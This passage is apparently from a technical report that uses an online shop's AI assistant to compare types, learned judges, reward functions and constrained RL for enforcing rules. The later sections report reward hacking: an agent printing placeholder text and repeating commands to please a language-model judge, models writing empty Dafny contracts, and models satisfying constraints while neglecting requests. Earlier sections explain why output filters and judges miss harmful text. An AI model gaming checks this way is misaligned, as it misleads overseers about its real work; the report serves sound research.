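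In *言語学的パイプラインに基づく妥当性の検証*, Matsubara, Hokazono and colleagues (2026) tried DTS on text from a financial business. They tested whether an expert's advice followed from a customer's survey answer, the help the customer wanted and the firm's way of working. A language model reduced the survey answers and the advice to single sentences and wrote the rules that connected them. The researchers replaced certain verbs that their parser handles badly. Of 30 test cases, 28 passed the type check and the prover found a proof for 23 (77%). The advice was valid in all 30, so the test doesn't show whether the system would reject advice that did not follow.

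### Classifiers as predicates

Bekki, Tanaka and Takahashi (2022), in *Learning Knowledge with Neural DTS*, fill the gap with trained classifiers. They replace each undefined predicate with a small neural network that takes an entity and returns a score between 0 and 1. The predicate holds if the score reaches a threshold:

```
λx. score x ≥ threshold  :  entity → type
```

The rest of the logic is unchanged, so a proof can combine the classifier's judgements with ordinary deductions. Iinuma and Bekki (2025), in *自然言語推論システム Neural DTSの学習アルゴリズムの実装*, give an example. Suppose the system has the premise that all noodles are cheap but no information on whether soba is a kind of noodle. Ordinary DTS can't prove that soba is cheap. Neural DTS uses the classifier to score whether soba is a kind of noodle, and if the score is high enough, the proof succeeds.

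This avoids the false axiom in `trySend`, because the classifier's verdict now defines the predicate. But a proof that a text is "not humiliating" would then show only that the text scored below the threshold. `Approved` has the same limitation, though its name makes this clearer.

The classifier learns from texts that its developers assume to be true. The system parses each sentence and extracts only the facts that follow logically from it. For instance, it does not extract "the parcel is damaged" from "If the parcel is damaged, the customer is angry". It creates false examples by combining entities and predicates at random, so some of them may be true.

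Iinuma and Bekki trained three kinds of network on Japanese example sentences and tested them on equal numbers of true and false cases. The best was right 78% of the time, while the other two scored 51% and 50%, no better than guessing. They conclude that none is accurate enough for practical use, and suspect that the networks had too little to learn from because most entities appeared in only one sentence. Bekki and colleagues point out that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, would fit the same definition. A better classifier could therefore replace these networks without changing the logic.

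### Predicates whose meaning shifts with context

A threshold fixes one boundary for every situation, but people draw the boundary differently depending on the situation. Barke and Murali give the example of `busy_intersection` in a rule for a self-driving car. What counts as busy differs between rush hour and two in the morning, and between a large city and a small town. Likewise, whether an email is humiliating depends on the conversation before it. If Ana has just joked about her own clumsiness, she may enjoy a reply in the same tone. `Humiliating` should therefore take the conversation as an argument, as well as the customer and the text.

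Barke and Murali propose that researchers develop natural-language theories for such predicates. People would describe the predicates in ordinary words, learned models would evaluate them, and the theory would state explicitly how they relate. For example, `busy_intersection` should entail `yield_before_turn`, and `rotten_food` should be incompatible with `safe_to_eat`. The theory could treat a shifting predicate as a probability, with the probabilities of "busy" and "not busy" adding up to one. It could also use degrees of confidence, or rules that new evidence can overturn.

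The shop owner could state that an email which mocks the customer is humiliating, and that no email is both humiliating and respectful. A program could use these relations to check the judge without defining any of the words. If the judge called a draft both humiliating and respectful, at least one verdict would be wrong, and the program could hold the email for a member of staff. The check would miss mistakes that are consistent with each other. For example, a judge that didn't detect sarcasm would probably call a sarcastic email respectful and not humiliating.

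Earlier projects supply some of what such theories need. Cyc, for instance, encoded common sense as axioms, and Wikidata collects facts on a large scale. But Barke and Murali know of no general framework for reasoning with learned predicates that may be wrong, and no well-founded way to record the entailments between them. They also describe the development of automatic solvers for these theories as completely unexplored. People can also restate the same idea in many ways, so a rule about mocking has to cover ridicule and making fun of someone too.

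The complaint about the approved email shows why ordinary logic is not enough. Fallible verdicts will eventually contradict one another, and in Lean a single contradiction makes every statement provable. PL-Guard avoids treating each verdict as certain by applying its rules to estimated probabilities, but its results depend on how accurate those probabilities are.

### How many errors get through

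Lean accepts `trySend` whether the judge is excellent or useless, so the owner has to estimate the judge's error rate separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant handles 10,000 requests and drafts a humiliating reply to 2% of them, or 200 drafts. The shop sends 2 humiliating emails if the judge misses 1% of these drafts, and 20 if it misses 10%.

The judge will also stop some harmless drafts. If the judge that misses 10% wrongly stops 5% of the 9,800 harmless drafts, it will raise 490 false alarms alongside 180 justified ones. Staff who reviewed the stopped emails would find nothing wrong with nearly three in four, and might start approving them without reading them.

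Measuring the judge's accuracy takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of humiliating drafts, the owner would need to test it on about 300 such drafts and find no misses. If only 2% of drafts are humiliating, people would have to read and label about 15,000 to find that many, and they would not always agree on the labels. The judge's true error rate could also be far worse than in either of these examples, as it was for the language model that judged the robot runs in the SENTINEL tests.

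These calculations are about ordinary requests, but someone who wants a screenshot of the shop's assistant insulting a customer can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the judge, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%.

### Several conditions and several judges

An email may have to satisfy several such conditions. If the owner also forbids threats, false promises, flattery and medical advice, each draft needs five verdicts. If each verdict is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. At a 10% error rate, that probability falls to 59%.

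If the errors always occurred together, all five verdicts would be right 99% of the time with the better judge and 90% with the worse one, so correlation helps here. In any proof that relies on several verdicts, the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The owner can therefore find an upper limit on the risk without knowing how strong the correlation is. With five verdicts, that limit is 5% for the better judge and 50% for the worse one.

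Correlation is harmful when two judges check the same condition as a precaution. Suppose the shop sends an email only if both approve it, and each judge misses a share p of the humiliating drafts. The chance that both miss the same draft is:

```
p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)
```

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same drafts. For two judges that each miss 10%, the illustrative figures are:

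| Correlation between the judges' misses | Drafts that both judges miss | Humiliating emails sent (of 200 drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20 |

Two language models are likely to miss many of the same drafts, since they have learned from similar text and sarcasm is hard for both. This effect can be large. With Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a single translation let through 4.8% of the wrong answers. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on the same answer about 0.01% of the time, and the service would probably have approved none of the 558 wrong answers, but it approved 10. Matsubara and colleagues also warn that using language models to evaluate other language models risks circular reasoning. As a second check, a person or a word list may miss more drafts overall than another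 model would, but still catch more of those the first model misses.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

Better judges would reduce these errors, but some researchers argue that no filter can remove them all. Glukhov and colleagues start with texts that describe programs and apply Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A filter that had to recognise every harmful program from its code would need such an algorithm.

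The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not strictly apply to real computers, though they point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that misjudges some programs. Type checkers, for example, reject any program they can't verify, including some harmless ones.

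Meijer describes a different obstacle, Rice's theorem, which applies even when the forbidden behaviour has an exact definition. Humiliation has no exact definition, but people can usually recognise it in a short email.

Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that also covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a reader may know how to recover a hidden meaning that the filter can't detect, so the filter can't guarantee that a harmless-looking text is harmless. This is a serious problem for a rule against leaking secrets, but it matters much less for the shop's third rule, because an email can humiliate Ana only if she understands it.

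The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is about filters that examine requests before a model receives them. It shows that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper's results are based on cryptography, and this theorem assumes that people can lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, and that harmless requests vary widely.

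Another of their theorems concerns filters that examine answers. For every model, there is a second model that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem assumes that neither the model nor the filter has direct access to the standard that determines what is harmful.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that there are some models which external filters cannot make safe. Their conclusion is broader, that external filters cannot make a model safe. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses which once looked contrived have led to real attacks. The theorems do not provide an error rate for any existing judge.

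They also observe that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so how much the result matters to the shop depends on the rule. A customer recognises a humiliating email as soon as she reads it, whereas a careless promise may look harmless until it leads to a lawsuit two years later. Some checks don't have to recognise harmful text. For example, `issue_refund` rejects a refund of 120 euros on a 100-euro order however the request is worded.

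The owner can also give the judge less to decide. Glukhov and colleagues note that a system restricted to approved outputs can't produce unexpected ones, although the restriction makes it less useful. Suppose the forty standard replies are harmless and cover 9,000 of the 10,000 requests. The judge then reads only 1,000 drafts. If 2% of those are humiliating, a judge that misses 10% of humiliating drafts lets 2 of the 20 through, the same number as the much better judge that read all 10,000. The real number would probably be higher, because the requests that no standard reply fits are likely to include those from the angriest customers and the most delicate complaints.

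## What reward functions can and cannot express

Reinforcement learning, the field in which agents learn by trial and error, describes acceptable behaviour with reward functions instead of types. A reward function gives states or actions a numerical score, and the agent learns to maximise the expected total. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising such a total. If he is right, the shop's owner could write all her rules as rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than accepting or rejecting it. Even if a reward function can express a rule, an agent may not learn to follow it.

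### One request and one answer

For a single request and a single answer, types and rewards can state the same rules. Suppose a program can decide the predicate `Safe q a` for every question q and answer a. The predicate then gives a reward:

```
def reward (q : Question) (a : Answer) : Nat :=
  if Safe q a then 1 else 0
```

As long as a question has at least one safe answer, the answers with the highest reward are exactly the safe ones. In the other direction, a threshold turns any reward that a program can calculate into a refinement type:

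```
def Acceptable (q : Question) : Type :=
  { a : Answer // reward q a ≥ 1 }
```

Both definitions take the question as an argument, so both can make the verdict depend on context, such as the total of the order.

Types can also use predicates that no program can decide, because whoever supplies a value also supplies a proof that it satisfies the predicate. A reward function can do the same if it requires the answer to include the proof and returns 1 only when the proof checker accepts it.

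Converting a reward to a type loses the reward's ranking of the outputs that the type accepts. A reward can score a friendly email 9 and a curt one 6, but a type that accepts both does not rank them.

### Two customers, one rule

Types and rewards start to differ when a rule concerns more than one decision. In reinforcement learning, a strategy chooses an action in every state, and its value is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

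Suppose Ana and Ben each return a camera one day after the deadline. The owner doesn't mind whether late customers get a refund or store credit, but the assistant must treat Ana and Ben alike. Its decision for one doesn't affect whether or when the other writes. This adapts a two-state example that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses to show the limits of rewards.

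Let A(x) be the reward the assistant can expect from Ana's request if it decides x, and B(y) the same for Ben. The value of a strategy is the sum of the two:

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value of the strategy | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | refund | A(refund) + B(refund) | yes |
| credit | credit | A(credit) + B(credit) | yes |
| refund | credit | A(refund) + B(credit) | no |
| credit | refund | A(credit) + B(refund) | no |

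The values of the two allowed (consistent) strategies add up to the same total as those of the two forbidden (inconsistent) ones, because both totals contain the same four terms. Suppose the owner chooses rewards that give both allowed strategies the highest possible value, M. Both totals are then 2M, and since neither forbidden value can exceed M, both must equal M. Any rewards that make both allowed strategies optimal therefore make both forbidden ones optimal too. The owner can't even rank both allowed strategies above both forbidden ones, because the totals would then differ.

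The owner can still make one consistent strategy the best, for instance by scoring refunds 1 and credit 0. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any strategy with a fixed action in each state, some reward makes that strategy optimal. But the owner would have to choose between refunds and credit in advance, and her rule leaves that choice open.

A type on a single call has the same problem:

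```
late_return : (c : Customer) → (d : Decision) →
              Allowed c d → Receipt
```

`Allowed` can depend on the customer and the decision, but not on what the other customer received. To permit both consistent strategies, it has to accept either decision for Ana and either for Ben, and then it also permits the inconsistent ones. A type on the whole strategy avoids this:

```
{ s : Customer → Decision // s ana = s ben }
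```

Its only members are the two consistent strategies. The checker can use it only on a strategy written as a function, so a model that decides case by case would first have to write its rule for late returns as a program.

A reward function could also express the rule if it scored whole strategies, giving 1 to a consistent strategy and 0 to any other. The limit therefore comes from how much of the agent's behaviour the function takes as input, and it applies equally to types and rewards.

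*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) scores several runs together. It expresses requirements in HyperLTL, the logic that compares runs, and turns each formula into a number. A comparison such as "the distance is less than 3" becomes the margin by which it holds, "and" becomes the smaller of two scores, and "always" the lowest score over time. In the paper's example, a medic may not enter a burning area until a firefighter has put out the fire there, so the score has to use both agents' paths. A reward function that received Ana's and Ben's cases together could likewise give a high score only when the two decisions match.

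### Sets and rankings of strategies

Abel and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider three things a person might mean by a task: a set of acceptable strategies, a partial ranking of strategies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. An example of the last is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty". For each of the three, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task allows a robot on a grid to go in any direction but requires it never to change direction.

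Whether a reward function can express a constraint depends on what the reward has to achieve. Suppose the shop may refuse Ana or Ben but not both. If each refund scores 1 and each refusal 0, refunding both customers totals 2, refunding only one totals 1, and refusing both totals 0. A threshold of 1 separates the three allowed strategies from the forbidden one, but an agent that maximises the total will always refund both. If all three allowed strategies must be equally good, no reward works, because refusing both would then be equally good too.

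Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable strategies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, rewards could express some but not all of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable strategies differed more from one another.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of its input, but the input includes a list of the acceptable strategies. With 1,000 customers and two possible decisions for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The list for "treat everyone alike" has only two entries, but the list for "do not refuse everyone" would be too long to write down, whereas a type can describe either set in one line.

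*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a way to compare such notations. It treats rewards as syntax whose meaning is a preference among strategies. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preference unchanged. In these terms, a type on whole strategies expresses the simplest kind of preference, which only separates acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones.

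Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem too strongly. In their version, every finite environment has some set of acceptable strategies that no Markov reward can express, but the original theorem shows only that some do. The stronger version fails for environments with a single state, where scoring acceptable actions 1 and the others 0 always works.

### Adding memory to the state

One objection to these results is that the state contained too little information. If Ana writes first, the system can record what she received and include it in the state when Ben writes. A reward of 1 for giving Ben what Ana received then makes both consistent strategies optimal and the inconsistent ones suboptimal. Adding the record also repairs the type on a single call, because `Allowed` can then require Ben's decision to match Ana's.

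Rules about order work the same way. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns 1 point for going to a coffee machine and then to an office. The robot's position alone does not determine the reward, because reaching the office earns the point only if the robot has already been to the machine.

A reward machine supplies the missing memory through a fixed number of internal states. It moves between them when certain events happen and gives a reward that depends on the move. The coffee task needs one state for "no coffee yet", one for "has coffee" and one for "delivered". These resemble the stages in the type `Case`. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine stores just enough history for the reward to depend only on the present again, so standard learning algorithms still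 work.

Two recent systems make such rewards more expressive. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) writes them in a temporal logic whose conditions can refer to typed data. In its warehouse example, a robot must first reach a box with the ID H123 that weighs less than 10, and then deliver it. An automatic solver tests these conditions at each step, so nobody has to program a separate test for each one. To keep the method practical, the paper leaves out the operator that compares a variable's current value with its value at the next step. A rule in this logic therefore can't compare a refund with an order total that the assistant read earlier, unless the state still includes the total.

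Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, specify rewards with runtime monitors that can store numbers. An ordinary reward machine can't check that some number of A events is followed by the same number of B events, because that number has no upper limit and the machine has only finitely many states. Their monitor can check this by keeping a count. In one test, the agent read a number between 1 and 10 and then had to visit a certain square that many times. Agents with these monitors learned the task for every number, while a rival method that the researchers had set up only for numbers up to 3 failed on larger ones. The test therefore mainly shows that their method doesn't require the developer to list every number in advance.

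A reward that may depend on the entire history can express any rule about a single run that a program can check, by scoring each finished run 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that such general functions make the reward machine unnecessary in theory, though the reward becomes more complicated.

The drawback is that the agent has more states to learn about. Suppose the assistant's task has 500 states and the owner adds a daily refund budget of 1,000 euros. The amount spent so far can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, giving up to 500,500 combinations. Adding a count from 0 to 3 for each of 100 customers multiplies this by 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A monitor that only enforces the limits avoids this problem because it only has to store and update 101 numbers. A learning agent has to work out what to do in each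 combination or generalise from those it has encountered. Donnelly and colleagues note that unlimited counters can make the number of states infinite, in which case simple learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to find the best strategy.

The agent also needs access to the memory. Otherwise it gets different rewards for the same action in what looks like the same state. When Donnelly and colleagues hid the monitor's state from the agent, it failed to learn the task reliably.

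Memory doesn't help with every rule. If Ana and Ben write at the same moment to two copies of the assistant, neither copy has a record of the other's decision.

### Gains that outweigh breaches

Rewards add up, so a large gain can outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. Suppose the shop's reward function gives 1 point per euro of profit and deducts 500 points for a refund issued before the return has arrived. A business customer promises an order worth 2,000 euros in profit if the assistant refunds a camera today. If the promise is reliable, breaking the rule earns 1,500 points more than obeying it. The type of `issue_refund` prevents this trade-off because it requires proof that the parcel has arrived, regardless of the profit.

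The obvious answer is a larger penalty, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large it must be. In its model, a breach puts the agent in a state that it can never leave and that costs C points at every step. Other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. After a fatal mistake, the agent can collect at most r_max for H more steps before the breach happens, whereas a safe agent earns at least r_min forever. Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ, safety is always the better choice if

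```
r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H  <  r_min
```

which is the same as

```
C  >  (r_max − r_min) / γ^H  −  r_max
```

With rewards between 0 and 10, γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the penalty must be larger than about 72 points per step. *ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate a sufficient penalty as it learns, so the developer doesn't have to calculate one.

The calculation assumes that the agent can always choose an action that is certain to be safe. If actions carry only some risk of a breach, then under any fixed penalty the agent will accept a small enough risk in exchange for a reward. With a penalty of 10,000 points and a gain of 5 points from a satisfied customer, the gain outweighs the expected penalty whenever the chance of a breach is below 1 in 2,000. Raising the penalty lowers that limit but never brings it to zero.

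An owner might want strict priority instead, so that the assistant first makes breaches as unlikely as possible and considers satisfaction only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum, which rules out strict priority except in special cases. Abel and Ho report that Bowling and colleagues found that Markov rewards can represent a preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. One of these four requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcomes, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Strict priority violates this condition, because any chance of a breach, however small, makes a gamble worse than a safe but unsatisfying outcome.

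The penalty calculation is consistent with these results because it only ensures that the best strategy is safe. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all strategies correctly, including mediocre ones, since training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. If the shop's assistant ends up with the third-best strategy, the assistant's safety depends on whether the reward also ranks safe strategies above unsafe ones at that level.

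A type doesn't remove the risk of a breach either, because its proofs are only as reliable as the warehouse's records.

### Limits on the average

Constrained optimisation is a compromise between penalising breaches in the reward and forbidding them outright. It measures breaches separately from reward, and selects the strategy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected level of breaches stays below a limit. A large reward can't raise the limit, but breaches can still happen within it.

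Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example of what this permits. In the shop version, 80% of refund requests are doubtful and 20% are clear. Every refund earns 1 point for satisfaction. For caution, a refund earns 1 point if the request is clear and loses 1 if it is doubtful. Refusing a doubtful request scores 0 on both, and the assistant always refunds clear ones. The owner requires an average caution score of at least 0.

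If the assistant refuses all doubtful requests, its average satisfaction is 0.2. If it pays all of them, its average caution score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which breaks the limit. The best strategy pays a quarter of the doubtful requests at random, which gives a caution score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 and a satisfaction of 0.4. But two customers in the same position may then get different answers, which breaks the rule that they be treated alike. Szepesvári acknowledges that such randomness is hard to justify to customers, and shows that without it, even finding out whether any strategy meets the constraints can be computationally very hard.

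The owner also cannot turn this constraint into a single reward by giving caution a weight λ. Paying a doubtful request would then be worth 1 − λ and refusing it 0. If λ is below 1, the agent does best by paying every doubtful request, and if λ is above 1, by paying none. If λ is 1, all choices are equally good, so no weight makes paying one in four the single best strategy.

Developers of language models use the same method. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start by requiring every possible reply to have a cost of at most 0. This is close to a type on each reply, but they consider the resulting problem too hard to solve with neural networks. Like earlier researchers, they therefore require only that the average cost be at most 0. Ten replies meet that limit if one has a cost of 9 and the other nine each have a cost of −1.

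The earlier method Safe RLHF solves the relaxed problem by training the model on the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusting λ during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch of replies exceeds the limit. A harmful reply in an otherwise harmless batch may therefore go unpenalized. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other variants, which require high confidence that the model is safe or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

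These methods suit harms that a shop can tolerate at a low rate, such as slow replies. There is no reason to enforce a rule like "never refund more than the order total" only on average, because a program can check every refund.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of ranking strategies. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every ranking that the second can. Five of the notations can each express something that the other four cannot:

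| Notation | How it scores a strategy | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | expected total reward, with a finite memory | reward an action only after certain earlier events |
| Linear temporal logic | probability that a run satisfies a formula | give very different scores to nearly identical strategies |
| Limit-average rewards | average reward per step in the long run | ignore everything that happens only at the start |
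| Regularised rewards | reward minus a term for how the strategy spreads its choices | reward or penalise randomness itself |
| Outer nonlinear rewards | a function of the expected total reward | treat all results above a threshold as equally good |

The second row matters for safety rules, such as never issuing a refund too early. Suppose one assistant always follows this rule and another breaks it once in a million requests. Over an endless run, the second will almost certainly break the rule at some point, so under temporal logic the first scores 1 and the second 0. With discounted rewards, which count later events for less, their scores are almost the same. A small shop's owner would probably find the discounted scores more useful, since no shop handles infinitely many requests.

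Unlike a reward function, a temporal logic formula can't rank three strategies as good, better and best when there is no randomness. Each run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so every strategy scores 0 or 1.

A reward assigned to each run cannot express some thresholds across runs, even if it can depend on the run's full history. For example, an owner may want at least half of all customers to receive a phone call and not care how many more do. Rewarding each run that includes a call would keep favoring more calls even after half of customers had received one. A function applied to the expected total can stop increasing at the threshold.

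Some notations in the comparison can express more than these five, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones is practical to optimise in general. They also find that some strict-priority rankings can't be represented by giving each whole strategy a number. The comparison covers only strategies that choose actions based on the current state alone, and it doesn't include types. One could define any of these rankings in Lean, since they are ordinary mathematics, but a definition doesn't help find a good strategy.

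### Concepts nobody has defined

Rewards do have an advantage with concepts like humiliation, because a program can learn a reward from examples. Subramani and colleagues mention a simulated agent that learned to do backflips. Nobody had written a formula for a backflip, but people could easily judge whether an attempt looked like one.

For text, people usually compare two replies to the same request. Du and colleagues use a standard model of such choices, in which the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

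```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))
```

If the scores are equal, the probability that y₁ is chosen is 50%, and if y₁ scores 2 points more, it is 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For the shop's third rule, staff could pick the more humiliating email from each pair of drafts, and training on those choices would produce a cost model for humiliation without anyone having to define the word.

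This advantage comes from learning, and types can use it too. A threshold turns the learned score into a predicate that `send_email` can require, just like the judge's verdict in `Approved`. The comparisons alone can't set that threshold, because they show which draft is worse but not whether either is acceptable. Adding 5 points to the score of every draft for one request would leave all the differences unchanged. This offset can also differ between requests, so a score of 3 may mean a harmless email to Ana and a cruel one to Ben. To set the threshold, staff would also have to judge whether individual drafts are acceptable.

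A reward function doesn't need a threshold for what counts as humiliating, since it can score less humiliating drafts higher. But if all the drafts are humiliating, one still scores highest, whereas a type can reject them all. Training a model on the score also rewards it for exploiting the score's errors.

Learning a reward function doesn't remove the limits on what it can express. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods assume a separate score for each step. If staff rated the assistant's decisions on late returns one at a time, they might find both Ana's refund and Ben's credit reasonable. They would notice the unequal treatment only if they saw the two cases together, and the learned reward function would need both cases as input to detect it.

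## Formal checks used as training rewards

A checker's verdict can serve as a training reward. In the shop, the type of `issue_refund` blocks a refund above the order total each time the assistant proposes one. A developer could also train the model on those verdicts so that it proposes fewer forbidden refunds. Several research groups now train models this way, mostly to improve their programming and ability to follow instructions. A recurring problem is that models learn to satisfy the check without doing the intended task.

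### From verdict to weights

The training repeats three steps. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a checker scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, explain how a widely used method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

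```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose Ana asks for 60 euros back on her 100-euro camera, and the model's four attempts are refunds of 60, 100, 40 and 120 euros. The check `a ≤ o.total` gives the first three a reward of 1 and the last a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75, so the advantage is about 0.58 for each accepted refund and −1.73 for the rejected one. Training makes the 120-euro refund less likely, but it reinforces the 100- and 40-euro refunds as much as the 60-euro one, because the check doesn't include the amount Ana asked for. If all four attempts had passed, each would have had an advantage of 0, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

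Using the check as a training reward changes how often the model proposes a forbidden refund, but it doesn't block those refunds or prove that the next proposal will be allowed. A model that passed every check in training can still propose a refund of 120 euros, so the shop has to keep the check in front of the refund tool if it wants a guarantee.

### Three levels of reward

Lean4AgenticRL, the system that scores agents with Lean during training, is for long tasks such as fixing a bug in a software project. A single verdict at the end of such a task doesn't tell the model which of its many steps helped. Wang and colleagues therefore combine verdicts at three levels:

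| Level | What the check looks for | What decides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | the solution works | the task's own tests | 1 or −1 |
| Stage, such as reproducing the bug | the stage achieved its postcondition | Lean or Python code for exact conditions, a language model for the others | 1 or −1 |
| Single step | no wasted action, such as repeating a command three times or printing fixed text | Lean and Python code | 0 or −1 |

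The stage score counts for half a point if the agent solved the task and a fifth of a point if it failed. Each step then receives one of these rewards:

| Task | Stage | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for a wasted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| solved | achieved its goal | 1.5 | −1 |
| solved | missed its goal | 0.5 | −1 |
| failed | achieved its goal | −0.8 | −1 |
| failed | missed its goal | −1.2 | −1.2 |

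Apart from the effect of wasted steps, a failed attempt can't score higher than a successful one, however many stages it completes. The system uses the stage and step scores only when all attempts at a task failed or at least three quarters succeeded, because the final verdicts in such groups are nearly all the same and give the model little to learn from. On one task, the 27-billion-parameter model failed before training and at the next two checkpoints, but the share of stages that achieved their goals rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The next checkpoint solved the task.

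Wang and colleagues trained two models and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified and on two versions of TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands:

| Benchmark | 9B model before | 9B model after | 27B model before | 27B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 44.0% | 64.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 19.3% | 32.8% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 16.1% | 29.5% | 69.6% | 77.3% |

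Some of this gain would probably have come from any further training on similar tasks. A shorter experiment compared the full method with training on the final verdict alone. On software tasks, the model trained on the final verdict improved for 15 steps but was back near its starting level by step 20, while the model trained with the full method improved over all 30 steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of Lean, because the full method also changes which steps GRPO compares with one another and uses language models to decide some of the stage verdicts. When another model reviewed these verdicts, it found 4.8% of them wrong.

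The penalties for wasted steps were necessary. Without them, the model learned to raise its scores from the language-model judge by printing placeholder text and rerunning commands. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, and solved 49.4% of the SWE-Bench tasks instead of 56.0%. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent obeys safety rules.

### Contracts that rule nothing out

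Huang and colleagues train models to write Dafny contracts for existing programs. Dafny can prove that a program meets its contract, but every program meets the postcondition `ensures true`, which permits any result. A reward for passing the verifier would therefore teach the model to write empty contracts.

Huang and colleagues use a reward with four parts. A reply earns 0.05 if it contains a Dafny file, 0.15 if the file compiles, 0.30 if Dafny proves the program correct, and up to 0.50 depending on how many wrong results the contract rejects. Under these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed the proof would earn only 0.20. They therefore give zero to empty contracts. They also give zero to replies that alter the program or tell Dafny to assume something without proof.

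They produce wrong results by running the program and changing its output. In their example, a method returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5, so a good contract should reject 3, 14 and 100. It should also reject 99 for an empty list. A contract that covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element rejects just one of these four wrong results. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects three.

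On a benchmark based on programming-contest problems, contracts from the 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of the wrong results, up from about 18% before this training. Dafny could prove only 10.4% of the model's attempts, though this was nearly twice as many as before. Both checks were needed, because a contract that is impossible to satisfy rejects the right result along with every wrong one. When Huang and colleagues removed the proof requirement for a smaller model, its contracts rejected more wrong results (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer passed the verifier than before the training.

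A result counts as wrong only if it differs from what the program produces, so if the program has a bug, a contract with a perfect score may describe the buggy behavior.

### Answers that meet only the constraint

For ordinary text, programs can usually check only the form of an answer. A typical training task combines a request with a constraint, such as a word limit, and the reward depends only on the constraint. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained several small models this way. Qwen3-1.7B satisfied the constraints on 22.2% of test prompts before training and 41.4% afterwards. But its average score for how well it dealt with the request, as rated by another language model, fell from 3.98 to 2.16 out of 10. The average length of its answers fell from 485 tokens (words or parts of words) to 152.

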